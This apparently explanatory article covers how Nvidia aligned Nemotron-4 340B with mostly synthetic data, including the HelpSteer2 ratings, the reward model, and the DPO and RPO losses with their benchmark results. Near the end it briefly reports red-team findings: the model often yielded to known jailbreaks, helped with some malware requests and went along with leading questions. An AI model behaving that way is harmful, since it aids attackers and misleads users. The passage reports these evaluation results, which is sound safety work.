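# Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B: aligning a language model with mostly synthetic data

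## How chat models were aligned before June 2024, and what Nvidia released

Nemotron-4 340B is a family of three large language models that the chip maker Nvidia released in June 2024. Anyone can download the weights, the learned numbers that make up each model. Language models produced over 98% of the data for the chat version's alignment training, and people annotated only about 20,000 examples.

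Nvidia's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) uses "alignment" to mean training that helps a model follow instructions, hold a conversation and solve problems. Safety overlaps with this but is separate, so a model can be well aligned in Nvidia's sense and still give dangerous help to anyone who asks for it clearly.

### From base model to instruct model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word, based on the tokens before it. Developers first train it on trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. This produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) compares how two models responded to the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gave George W. Bush's name,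 then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, an instruct model, meaning a base model that has had alignment training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. In Lambert's view, most of an instruct model's knowledge comes from the base model, which limits how capable it can become, and the later training tries to reach that limit.

Alignment usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers token by token. This simple method quickly turns a model that only continues text into one that responds to requests. But somebody has to write every answer, and a good answer alone doesn't show what would have made it worse.

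Judging a response is often easier than writing one. Most people could not define what makes an explanation of the moon landing helpful to a six-year-old, but they can read two attempts and pick the better one. Their choice produces a preference pair, which is a prompt with two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. When Meta's researchers collected such pairs for *Llama 2* (2023), they asked annotators to write a prompt and choose the better of two responses, which came from two variants of the model. The annotators also rated how much better it was on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure.

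Having people judge every response a model writes during training would be too expensive, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their judgments. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers train it to score the chosen response in each pair higher than the rejected one. They typically build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a score.

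Reward models only roughly approximate human judgment. Meta's reward model for helpfulness picked the same response as the annotators in 63.2% of held-out helpfulness pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. It reached 80.7% on pairs where annotators had found one response significantly better, but only 54.7% on pairs they had judged closest in quality. The annotators also agreed with each other less on close pairs, so part of the shortfall probably comes from the labels rather than the model.

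Developers can then use the reward model for reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen earlier copy of itself, the reference policy. Without it, the policy could learn to exploit flaws in the reward model and earn high scores for poor answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT made this sequence of SFT, reward model and reinforcement learning the standard recipe in 2022. By Lambert's count, InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 instruction examples, 100,000 preference examples and 100,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

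Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with the reference policy as the baseline. Lambert estimates that DPO gets about 80% or more of the final performance at far lower cost, and describes it as the dominant method for open models in 2024. Nvidia used DPO and its own variant, but it still trained a reward model because a good one is also useful for sorting training data before fine-tuning.

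### What the data cost, and who could use it

For a while, people trying to reproduce RLHF followed a rule of thumb of 10,000 good instructions and 100,000 preferences, according to *A recipe for frontier model post-training*, a summer 2024 post in the Interconnects newsletter. The large companies were already using far more. For Llama 2, Meta stopped buying written demonstrations at 27,540, after its researchers compared 180 human-written answers with output from their fine-tuned model and found the model's answers were often just as good. They moved the annotation effort to comparisons and collected 1,418,091.

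The accuracy of Meta's reward models was still climbing as the data grew. Each new version of the chat model also produced somewhat different responses, and a reward model that had not been trained on such responses became less reliable. Meta therefore gathered new comparisons every week and trained five successive RLHF versions. For Llama 3, released in April 2024, Meta reported over 10 million human-annotated examples in total but did not say how many were demonstrations and how many were comparisons. A reader of these disclosures would reasonably have concluded that a competitive chat model needed millions of human labels.

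Those labels are expensive. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) estimates that, as of 2026, one human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while a label from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. At those prices, Meta's Llama 2 comparisons would cost between $1.4 million and $14 million, and the same number of machine labels about $14,000 at most. This is only a rough guide to 2023, when capable models cost more to run. Still, Interconnects used the Llama 2 figures and industry rumour to guess that Meta had spent $10 million to $20 million or more on preference data for a single final model, which is not far from the $14 million figure.

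Human and synthetic preference data differ in their errors as well as their price. The same textbook describes human preference data as noisy but low in bias, and synthetic preference data, which a model writes or labels in place of a person, as less noisy but more biased. Human annotators disagree with one another, but much of that disagreement averages out. A single AI judge is consistent, so its errors tend to go in the same direction, and buying more of its labels does not correct them.

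Some human-labelled data was freely available for commercial use. Anthropic had published over 160,000 comparisons under the name HH-RLHF, and the volunteer project Open Assistant offered a similar number of messages in 35 languages. But both sets had fallen behind. In *HelpSteer2*, Nvidia's paper on the preference data for Nemotron, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on each set, starting from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They tested the models on RewardBench, a public benchmark that checks whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The Open Assistant version scored 79.1% and the HH-RLHF version 73.9%. ArmoRM, whose developers had used data generated by GPT-4, scored 90.8% despite being about a ninth of the size. The training methods also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the data alone.

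Manning, a technical publisher, credits Anthropic's Constitutional AI of 2022 with the earliest large-scale use of synthetic data for RLHF. A model revised answers and generated preference data, guided by written principles. UltraFeedback, one of several public datasets of AI-made preference labels, followed in 2023 and took its labels from GPT-4. Lambert argues in *Lecture 7*, part of a course on the subject, that synthetic data only worked for this purpose once GPT-4-class models had arrived, which would explain why these datasets appeared when they did.

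OpenAI's terms restricted how companies could use GPT-4's labels. In March 2023, OpenAI (2023) forbade customers to "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI". OpenAI's *Business Terms* for developers contain the same ban, but allow customers to fine-tune models that OpenAI offers and to build classifiers that they do not distribute or sell. A reward model for private use might conceivably qualify as such a classifier, but a public one could not, and neither could a chat model. Switching to an open-weight model did not necessarily avoid such restrictions. Under the Llama 3 licence, Meta barred users from improving any other large language model with Llama 3's output, though it later dropped the restriction.

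So a company that wanted to train and sell its own chat model could pay for human labels, settle for ageing public ones, or use GPT-4's and accept a legal risk. Wang and colleagues made this argument when explaining why they had collected new data. A strong generator and a strong judge, both with licences that put no limits on the output, would have made this choice unnecessary. Permissively licensed models were already available (Nvidia began its own data generation with one, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B), so companies mainly lacked stronger ones, above all a good judge.

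### The June 2024 release

Nvidia published three models. Nemotron-4-340B-Base is the text predictor, Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct is the chat model made from it, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scores responses. The base model has about 341 billion parameters, nearly five times as many as the largest Llama 3 model then available. Nvidia trained it on 9 trillion tokens, of which 70% were English text, 15% text in other languages and 15% code. In a separate phase covering the last trillion tokens, Nvidia gave more weight to the better sources and added a small number of question-and-answer examples, so the base model's training included a little alignment-style data before alignment began.

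The context window, the amount of text the model can handle at once, was 4,096 tokens, or around 3,000 English words for prompt and response together. This was half the size of Llama 3's. Nvidia was promoting the model as a data generator, but the short window ruled out training examples built on long documents.

Nvidia released the models with training and inference code, the prompts it had used to generate data, and HelpSteer2, its set of about 10,000 human-rated response pairs. Its list of contributions does not include the pretraining corpus, so outsiders could study and reuse the alignment recipe much more easily than they could rebuild the base model.

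The licence matters as much as the weights because its terms were mild for a company that had been avoiding GPT-4's labels. Nvidia's *Open Model License Agreement* (2024) permits commercial use and modification, and Nvidia claims no ownership of anything the models generate. Outputs do not count as a "Derivative Model", so a model trained on Nemotron's text does not inherit Nemotron's terms simply because of that training. The agreement does not ban building competitors. However, users lose the licence if they sue anyone on the ground that the model infringes a copyright or patent. Nvidia can also revise the terms to meet legal requirements, and users must then accept the new version or stop using the model.

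In its announcement, Nvidia said good training data was often too expensive and hard to obtain, and offered the family as a free way for developers to make their own. The Instruct model generates examples, and the Reward model scores them so that developers can discard the weak ones. The technical report singles out training smaller language models as the main use. This is a sensible role for a model of this size because serving 340 billion parameters to the public is costly, whereas a team can run a large model for a few weeks, keep the data and put a much smaller model trained on it into its product.

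Nvidia also sells products that the release promotes. In its announcement, it steers developers towards its NeMo software for fine-tuning, its TensorRT-LLM software for running models, its DGX Cloud service and its paid enterprise platform. It sized the models to fit on a single DGX H100, an Nvidia server with eight Nvidia processors. The Decoder's *Nvidia releases free LLMs that match GPT-4 in some benchmarks* called the framing "a very strategic move", since Nvidia was not setting itself up as a rival to Llama 3 or GPT-4, and other people need more processors as they train more models. This commercial interest doesn't count against the method, but it explains why a hardware company would give away a method that others might have kept to themselves, and it is a reason to look for outside tests of how well the method works.

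Despite the similar name, the Nemotron 4 family that Nvidia announced on December 1, 2026 is a different, later generation of models than Nemotron-4 340B. Its first model, Nemotron 4 Super, is due in early 2027.

In the 2024 pipeline, Nvidia first trained a reward model on the human ratings in HelpSteer2. A language model then generated prompts, conversations and competing responses, and Nvidia used the reward model to filter out weak conversations and pick the chosen response in each pair. Fine-tuning began with SFT on code, followed by SFT on general tasks, DPO, and three rounds of Nvidia's own variant, reward-aware preference optimization. The newly aligned model then generated data for aligning a better base model, and the cycle repeated. Nvidia ran these cycles while it was still pretraining the 340-billion-parameter model, so the early cycles aligned unfinished checkpoints of it.

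## The reward model and the making of the training data

The reward model that filtered and ranked Nvidia's training data learned from HelpSteer2, a set of human ratings less than a hundredth the size of Meta's comparison set for Llama 2.

### The HelpSteer2 ratings

HelpSteer2 contains 21,362 human-rated responses, two for each of its 10,681 prompts. Over 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users post their conversations. To avoid licence problems, Wang and colleagues kept only what the users had typed. About 29% of the prompts included earlier turns of a conversation, and an in-house model wrote new assistant replies for those turns. The team sorted the prompts into roughly 1,000 topics and sampled evenly across them. It also removed prompts containing code, because the raters had no programming expertise.

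Nvidia's own models wrote about 86% of the responses, Mixtral 8x7B wrote 7.9% and human annotators wrote 5.9%. The labelling company Scale AI supplied about 1,000 raters in the United States. At least three of them scored each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes:

- helpfulness, the overall usefulness of the response
- correctness, whether it includes all the relevant facts without errors
- coherence, its clarity and consistency
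- complexity, the expertise someone would need to write it
- verbosity, the amount of detail relative to what the prompt asked for

When the helpfulness scores for a response differed by more than two points, two more people rated it. Nvidia then kept the three ratings that agreed most closely.

Wang and colleagues measured agreement between raters with quadratic weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Each disagreement is weighted by the square of the difference between the scores, so a 0 against a 4 counts sixteen times as much as a 0 against a 1. Kappa for helpfulness was 0.465 in the first batches. It rose to 0.706 after Nvidia and Scale AI clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable raters and added human reviews. Nvidia then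 dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which raters still differed by more than two points, which raised kappa to 0.791.

Part of that rise is automatic, because removing annotations that disagree raises agreement, and Nvidia and Scale AI discarded about half of all annotations. The 0.791 figure therefore measures how consistent the remaining labels are, and it overstates how far people agree about helpfulness in general. Consistent labels may well be what matters for training a reward model, but the set probably under-represents prompts on which reasonable people differ.

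Agreement on the other attributes varied, ending at 0.793 for correctness but only about 0.43 for coherence and complexity. Helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94, so those two scores carry nearly the same information. Verbosity had almost no correlation with helpfulness (0.06), which was useful to Nvidia because reward models often learn to give longer answers higher scores.

### From five scores to one reward

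Nvidia replaced the last layer of the 340B base model with a linear layer that outputs five attribute scores instead of the usual single score. The base model represents the prompt and response as a list of 18,432 values at the final token, and the new layer multiplies these by learned weights to predict the scores. Training minimises the squared difference between each predicted score and the human one. Nvidia made two passes through the HelpSteer2 data.

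A weighted sum turns the five predictions into a single reward. The model card, Nvidia's *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward*, recommends these weights:

reward = 0.30 × helpfulness + 0.74 × correctness + 0.46 × coherence + 0.47 × complexity − 0.33 × verbosity

Suppose someone asks why the moon has phases. Response A explains it correctly in three sentences, while Response B takes five paragraphs and gets one detail wrong. The scores below are invented, and real predictions would have decimals.

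| Attribute | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.30 | 3 | 3 |
| Correctness | 0.74 | 4 | 3 |
| Coherence | 0.46 | 4 | 4 |
| Complexity | 0.47 | 1 | 2 |
| Verbosity | −0.33 | 1 | 3 |
| **Reward** | | **5.84** | **4.91** |

A scores 0.93 higher than B. Correctness adds 0.74 to A's lead and brevity adds 0.66, while B's greater complexity reduces it by 0.47. Even if B had made no mistake, A would still lead by 0.19 because of the penalty on verbosity.

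Nvidia does not explain in the card how it chose the weights. For the smaller reward model that Nvidia built on Llama 3 70B, Wang and colleagues used 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness and 0.45 for coherence, because they found that these weights best separated good from bad responses on the RewardBench prompts. If Nvidia chose the 340B model's weights the same way, RewardBench was not a fully unseen test for it. The effect on its score was probably small, since there were only five weights to adjust.

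### Regression against pairwise training

Most earlier reward models learned from pairs of responses. Under the usual Bradley-Terry approach, the probability that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Nvidia instead used regression to predict each response's ratings. Wang and colleagues gave two main reasons for this choice.

A preference between two responses does not show why one won. If longer responses win more often, a pairwise reward model can learn to score length as quality. A regression model has to predict verbosity separately, which should help it separate length from quality.

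The other reason for using regression is that it makes scores comparable across prompts. Pairwise training uses only the differences between rewards for responses to the same prompt, so adding the same amount to all of those rewards leaves the training objective unchanged. A response with a reward of 4 on one prompt may then be worse than a response with a reward of 2 on another. Regression ties the scores to the raters' scale, so a developer can discard everything below a single threshold, as Nvidia did when filtering its conversations.

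In October 2024 Nvidia tested whether regression was also more accurate. It had asked the HelpSteer2 raters which of the two responses they preferred and how strongly, but had not published the answers. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released these answers and trained both types of model on the same prompts and responses, starting from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The best regression model scored 93.0% on RewardBench. The best pairwise model, which gave strong preferences more weight in training, scored 92.7%, a gap too small to favour either type.

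The regression model that reached 93.0% predicted only helpfulness. The version that predicted all five attributes scored 92.4%, so the extra attributes did not improve accuracy here, though they may help interpretability. Combining regression with pairwise training worked better than using either alone. When the team trained a helpfulness regression model first and then continued with pairwise training, the score rose to 93.7%, and extrapolating further in the direction of the second stage's changes raised it to 94.1%. Regression is still more practical for filtering, because the combined model's rewards, which ranged from −33.5 to about 2.7 on RewardBench responses, mean little except when comparing responses to the same prompt.

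### What the accuracy tests found

*RewardBench* (2024) was the first public benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 pairs of responses, and random guessing would score 50%. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scored 92.0% overall, the highest of any model when Nvidia released it. On Chat-Hard, the category that tests whether a model can tell excellent answers from good ones, it scored 87.1%, compared with 80.6% for the best model from another developer. The 70B model trained on the same ratings scored 88.8% overall, ahead of every GPT-4 version in Nvidia's comparison, so the data seems to explain most of the performance, with the larger base model adding about three points.

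In such tests, a stronger model often wrote the better response and a weaker model the worse one, so a reward model can score well by recognising the stronger model's style. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write both responses for most items, with an error in one. They also produced each response in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In the Hard comparisons, the wrong response has the more elaborate style.

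On this benchmark the Nvidia model averaged 69.5%, where guessing again gives 50%. It ranked third of nearly 40 models, 0.6 points behind the leader. It scored 87.5% on safety but about 60% on both maths and code. On the Hard comparisons it scored 56.1%, while the overall leader, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model, scored 46.6%. So the Nvidia model ignored style better than most, as Nvidia's argument about verbosity would predict, but it still didn't do so well.

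Liu, Yao and colleagues also plotted the model's correctness scores against its verbosity scores. Correct and incorrect responses separated clearly only in the safety items and overlapped heavily in maths and code, perhaps partly because HelpSteer2 had no coding prompts. The same model had scored 93.7% on RewardBench's Reasoning category, which is also made of maths and code, so that high score is weak evidence that it can catch a subtle mistake in a well-presented solution. The RM-Bench team describes comparing multi-attribute models attribute by attribute, so the 69.5% may differ from what Nvidia's weighted sum would score.

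By 2025 Nvidia's reward model no longer led. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University averaged results over RewardBench and three newer measures. The Nvidia model scored 70.5, GPT-4o 71.3, and DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter model 72.8 when it produced 32 written judgments per item and combined the best of them. The Nvidia model scored only 59.3% on predicting the votes of ordinary chatbot users.

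Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonGRM*, found a larger gap with a 32-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it chooses. Their model averaged 83.3% over three tests, and Nvidia's averaged 77.1%. Nearly all of the difference came from RM-Bench, where the models scored 86.3% and 69.5%. On the original RewardBench they scored almost the same, 92.3% and 92.0%, so the older test no longer separated models that differ a good deal in how well they detect errors.

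Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a harder successor to RewardBench with mostly unseen human prompts and usually one right answer among four, so guessing gets 25%. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model led with 84.1%. The Nvidia model is not in the table of top models, which ends at 72.5%, so it may have scored lower or not been tested. Developers were still using the benchmark in September 2026, when *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) included it alongside PPE, RMB and JudgeBench. In the 2025 comparisons, the Nvidia model scored 59.3% on PPE preferences, 60.8% on PPE correctness and 69.9% on RMB, all well below its RewardBench result.

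None of these scores directly measures the quality of the chat model that the reward model helps to produce. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with results after reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model worked best in reinforcement learning when it came from the same family as the model being trained. Nvidia's reward model met that condition, but Nvidia used it to select data and not for reinforcement learning, so the finding may not apply.

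Nvidia has since deprecated the hosted version of the reward model, according to its *nemotron-4-340b-reward* page. Nvidia's data-curation documentation, *Reward Models*, still lists the model as a way to filter conversations.

### Making the prompts and conversations

Nvidia began by generating prompts. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, it asked Mixtral 8x7B for broad topics and then for subtopics, and added topics its staff had collected, for a total of about 3,000. Mixtral wrote questions and writing tasks on each topic. Its first attempts were usually very short, so Nvidia had it rewrite them with more detail. For questions about a given text, Mixtral received web documents and wrote instructions to go with them. For maths and programming, it started from 17,000 maths keywords and 12,000 Python keywords.

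Some prompts also included an instruction that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. Nvidia took the templates for these instructions from the paper that introduced IFEval, a benchmark it also used to evaluate the finished model. Gains on IFEval may therefore partly reflect training on the same kinds of instructions.

Nvidia mixed its synthetic prompts with real requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations, and used ShareGPT for the opening messages of two-turn prompts. The LMSYS requests were harder than the synthetic prompts, and the reward model gave Mixtral's answers to them lower helpfulness scores on average. Nvidia removed LMSYS prompts flagged as potentially unsafe from the supervised fine-tuning data but kept them for preference training, where the model could learn to distinguish safe responses from unsafe ones.

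To turn prompts into conversations, Nvidia had one model play both the assistant and the user for three turns. The company gave the simulated user an explicit personality and cut polite phrases such as thanks, which real users write less often. The reward model then scored each conversation, and Nvidia discarded those below a fixed threshold. For code, Nvidia instead had a language model repeatedly vary a small number of good examples, and another model call checked that the results were correct.

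### Choosing a judge for the preference pairs

For preference pairs, Nvidia collected several responses to each prompt from different intermediate versions of its models. It also made harder pairs, with responses closer in quality, by sampling its best model several times. It then had to choose the better response in each pair.

Nvidia chose between responses by checking whether they were correct when it could. The maths datasets GSM8K and MATH come with answers, and a short program can check whether a response has the number of paragraphs the prompt asked for. Nvidia labelled a correct response as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected. This avoids the reward model's weakness in maths, at least for problems with a known answer.

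Most prompts have no known correct answer to check responses against. In early rounds, Nvidia had a language model choose the better of two responses. Because such judges can favour whichever response comes first, Nvidia ran each comparison twice with the order swapped and kept the pair only if the choice stayed the same. It later switched to the reward model, which scores each response separately, so order can't affect the scores. Nvidia made the switch because the reward model was right 87% of the time on Chat-Hard, compared with 54% for the language-model judge.

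An accuracy of 54% is barely better than guessing, so the switch was clearly right for Nvidia. The result is weaker evidence that reward models are better than language-model judges in general, because two versions of GPT-4 scored 74% and 75% on Chat-Hard in Nvidia's RewardBench table. Using one of them as the judge would have cut the gap to about 12 points, but OpenAI's terms made that risky.

Nvidia's reward model may have favored responses from many of the models it scored, because it shared a base with them. Malik and colleagues found that reward models tend to rank responses from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models do. The scores also indicated how much better one response was than another, and Nvidia later used these differences in reward-aware preference optimization.

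### What "98% synthetic" counts

Of the roughly 20,000 human-annotated examples, half were for supervised fine-tuning and half came from HelpSteer2. The training stages used about 800,000 code examples, 200,000 general examples, 160,000 preference pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO) and 300,000 for reward-aware preference optimization. The human-annotated examples are about 1.4% of this 1.46 million total, which supports the claim that over 98% of the data was synthetic.

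This calculation is rough because some examples may appear in more than one stage, and because the totals leave out reward model training, which was the main use of HelpSteer2. The result also depends on the 800,000 code examples, without which the human share would be about 3%.

The total counts HelpSteer2 as 10,000 examples, but the dataset is based on about 64,000 individual ratings, with three retained for each of 21,362 responses. The researchers discarded about half of all annotations, so people probably made around twice that many.

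The count excludes other human work. Real users wrote the LMSYS and ShareGPT prompts, and people wrote the maths problems and the solutions that supplied the correct answers. Nvidia also added existing datasets with human-written or human-annotated material, including FinQA for questions about financial reports and WikiTableQuestions for questions about tables. Nvidia does not list the contents of its 10,000 human examples for supervised fine-tuning, so they may already include some of this material. A company repeating the recipe could get most of these sources for free, but it would still depend on human work.

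## Fine-tuning with DPO and reward-aware preference optimization

Nvidia used this data to train the 340B base model in four stages, the last of which was reward-aware preference optimization (RPO).

### Why Nvidia split supervised fine-tuning in two

Developers usually mix all their example conversations and run SFT once. Nvidia found that skills learned at the same time could interfere with each other, most clearly in coding. It tried changing the proportions of the mix, but no mix worked for every coding task, so it taught code first and everything else afterwards. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* reports better results on all tasks but gives no scores for single-stage training, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

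The code stage used about 800,000 examples, which Nvidia made from a few good ones using a method it calls Genetic Instruct. A language model writes new problems based on existing ones or alters old ones, then solves them. A second model call checks the results, and those that pass join the pool used to create the next generation. Several pools can grow in parallel. Nvidia then removed duplicates and filtered the remaining examples. Some faulty solutions probably survived because a language model judged correctness.

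In the general stage, Nvidia trained the model on 200,000 examples for three epochs. It added 2% of the earlier code examples to limit forgetting.

### The DPO loss

DPO has the same aim as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to raise the expected reward while keeping the policy close to the reference policy. For any reward function r, the policy that does this best is:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

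Here x is the prompt and y is a response. π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to the whole response, and π₀(y|x) is the reference policy's probability for it. The constant β sets how strongly training holds the policy to the reference, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

So every policy implies a reward, which is high for responses that have become more likely than they were under the reference policy. Z(x) is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. For a chosen response C and a rejected response R, the policy's implied reward gap is:

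a = β log[π(C|x) / π₀(C|x)] − β log[π(R|x) / π₀(R|x)]

DPO loss = −log σ(a)

The function σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a)) turns the gap a into the probability that C beats R under the Bradley-Terry model. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so a is 0 and σ(a) is 0.5. The loss falls towards zero as a grows.

### What went wrong with DPO

During DPO, Nvidia saw the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fall while the gap between them grew, even when the chosen response was good. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap. Suppose training makes the chosen response half as likely as before and the rejected one a tenth as likely. The gap is then β log 5, which is positive, so the loss falls even though the model is less likely to give the good answer. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may not be in the training data.

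A drop in the probabilities of both responses isn't always bad. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* that both responses in a pair may be good, or both may be poor, and a preference label does not show which. It would make sense to imitate both if they are good and to forget both if they are poor, but DPO treats the two cases alike.

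Nvidia also found that the model overfitted if DPO ran long enough. When the model improved on one test, such as the conversation benchmark MT-Bench, it usually got worse on another, such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions.

To counter these problems, Nvidia added an SFT term that directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen response:

total loss = DPO loss − λ log π(C|x)

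Nvidia tried values of λ between 0.00001 and 0.001, and values of β between 0.0003 and 0.003. At the start of training, DPO pushes log π(C|x) up with a strength of β/2, so the SFT term could have a similar effect despite its small weight if Nvidia summed it over all the tokens in a response. Nvidia considered the SFT term especially useful because the reference policy had not written the responses in the preference pairs.

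The SFT term teaches the model to copy chosen responses, so they have to be good, not just better than the rejected ones. For prompts without a known answer, Nvidia used the reward model to keep only pairs with a high-quality chosen response. This left 160,000 pairs, and the model trained on them once.

### How RPO sets a target for each pair

DPO also ignores how much better the chosen response is. Some of Nvidia's rejected responses were far worse than the chosen ones, but others were nearly as good, and pushing those pairs apart makes the model unlearn good answers. RPO instead gives each pair a target gap based on the reward model's scores:

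b = η[r(x, C) − r(x, R)]

Here r is the reward model's score, and η is a scaling factor that Nvidia set to 1. The loss measures how far the policy's gap a is from b:

RPO loss = σ(b) log[σ(b) / σ(a)] + (1 − σ(b)) log[(1 − σ(b)) / (1 − σ(a))]

This is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. C's probability of winning is σ(b) in the distribution based on the reward model and σ(a) in the one based on the policy. The loss is zero when a equals b and positive otherwise.

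The gradient with respect to a shows which way training moves the gap. The derivative of log σ(a) is 1 − σ(a), and the derivative of log(1 − σ(a)) is −σ(a), so:

RPO gradient = −σ(b)(1 − σ(a)) + (1 − σ(b))σ(a) = σ(a) − σ(b)

Training moves the gap a in the opposite direction to the gradient. Reward-aware preference optimization increases a when it is below b, decreases it when it is above b, and stops when they are equal. The DPO gradient is σ(a) − 1, which is negative for any finite a, so DPO always increases a.

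This example assumes a policy whose gap has reached a = 1, where σ(a) is 0.731. The middle row uses the reward gap of 0.93 from the example about the moon's phases.

| Reward model's gap b | DPO gradient | RPO gradient | Effect of RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.269 | +0.181 | narrows the gap |
| 0.93 | −0.269 | +0.014 | barely changes it |
| 2 | −0.269 | −0.150 | widens the gap |

DPO is the limit of RPO as b goes to infinity, so in effect it treats every chosen response as infinitely better than the rejected one. In that limit, σ(b) approaches 1, the second term of the RPO loss vanishes, and the first becomes −log σ(a), which is the DPO loss. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, a later Nvidia study.

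Like DPO's loss, RPO's depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so the probabilities of both can still fall together. Nvidia kept the SFT term, with a weight of 0.00001. Any error in the reward model's scores also becomes an error in RPO's target.

Nvidia started RPO from the DPO model and used 300,000 pairs, with a looser quality filter on the chosen responses. It ran three rounds, each using the previous round's model as both the starting point and the reference policy. Changing the reference policy resets a to zero, so the stopping point applies only within a round and the total gap can keep growing across rounds.

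### What each stage changed

Nvidia tested the model after every stage. In the table below, MT-Bench is a score out of 10 from GPT-4 Turbo. GSM8K contains school maths problems, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks. IFEval is the percentage of prompts for which the model followed every checkable instruction.

| Test | Code SFT | General SFT | DPO | RPO 1 | RPO 2 | RPO 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
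| MT-Bench | 6.79 | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| MMLU | 72.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K | 77.6 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval | 70.7 | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval | 46.4 | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

Code SFT raised HumanEval from the base model's 57.3 to 70.7. General SFT then lowered it by about four points, so the model lost some coding skill despite the repeated code examples. DPO changed every score by less than a point, and MT-Bench fell slightly.

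The largest late gain came in the first round of RPO, when IFEval rose from 61.7 to 78.2. MT-Bench rose from 7.90 to 8.22 over all three rounds, with almost all of the gain in the first. Nvidia's claim that RPO improved every metric uniformly is true if we compare the start with the finish, but HumanEval dipped in the second round and MT-Bench in the third. The HumanEval dip amounts to about four of its 164 problems.

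The table can't show how much of the gain came from the RPO loss, because Nvidia also changed the data, from 160,000 strictly filtered pairs to 300,000 less strictly filtered ones, and the RPO rounds added more training. A fair comparison would be three more rounds of DPO on the same 300,000 pairs, but Nvidia doesn't report one.

### The finished model in 2024

Compared with other open models of mid-2024, Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct was strong at chat and following instructions but weaker at code. It scored 54.2 on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user prompts with answers judged by an AI, against 48.1 for Alibaba's Qwen 2 72B and 41.1 for Llama 3 70B. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, it scored 79.9, above the 77.1 of GPT-4-1106, a version from November 2023. But it scored only 73.2 on HumanEval, a coding test, behind Llama 3 at 81.7 and Qwen 2 at 86.0, despite training on 800,000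 code examples. The MT-Bench results in Nvidia's *Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct* model card show a similar weakness, with 6.70 for coding and 6.40 for reasoning but at least 8.40 in every other category.

Nvidia also had trained annotators compare the model with GPT-4-1106 on 136 prompts. They rated the responses, shown in random order, on a six-point scale, and Nvidia converted the ratings into 28.2% wins, 46.6% ties and 25.2% losses. These percentages match 115 wins, 190 ties and 103 losses, which would be three judgments per prompt. A lead of 12 judgments out of 408 could easily be due to chance, so the result is best read as a draw. The model did worse than GPT-4-1106 at extracting information and rewriting text. Annotators found its responses too long 20.1% of the time, compared with 25.7% for GPT-4-1106. The difference may partly reflect the reward model's penalty on verbosity.

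Nvidia's model did less well when judged automatically. On AlpacaEval 2.0, its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4-1106 was 41.5%.

The model rarely gave unsafe responses to Nvidia's own set of risky prompts, and its rate was similar to Llama 3 70B's. Nvidia's own classifier labeled the responses, and Nvidia had not yet measured the classifier's error rate against human labels. The model did much worse against deliberate attacks. In an automated scan, it passed fewer than 30% of the tests that used known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. It also refused only some requests for help with malicious software and often gave wrong answers to leading questions. Nvidia noted that training a model to be helpful tends to make it easier to jailbreak.

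### Nvidia's controlled study of RPO
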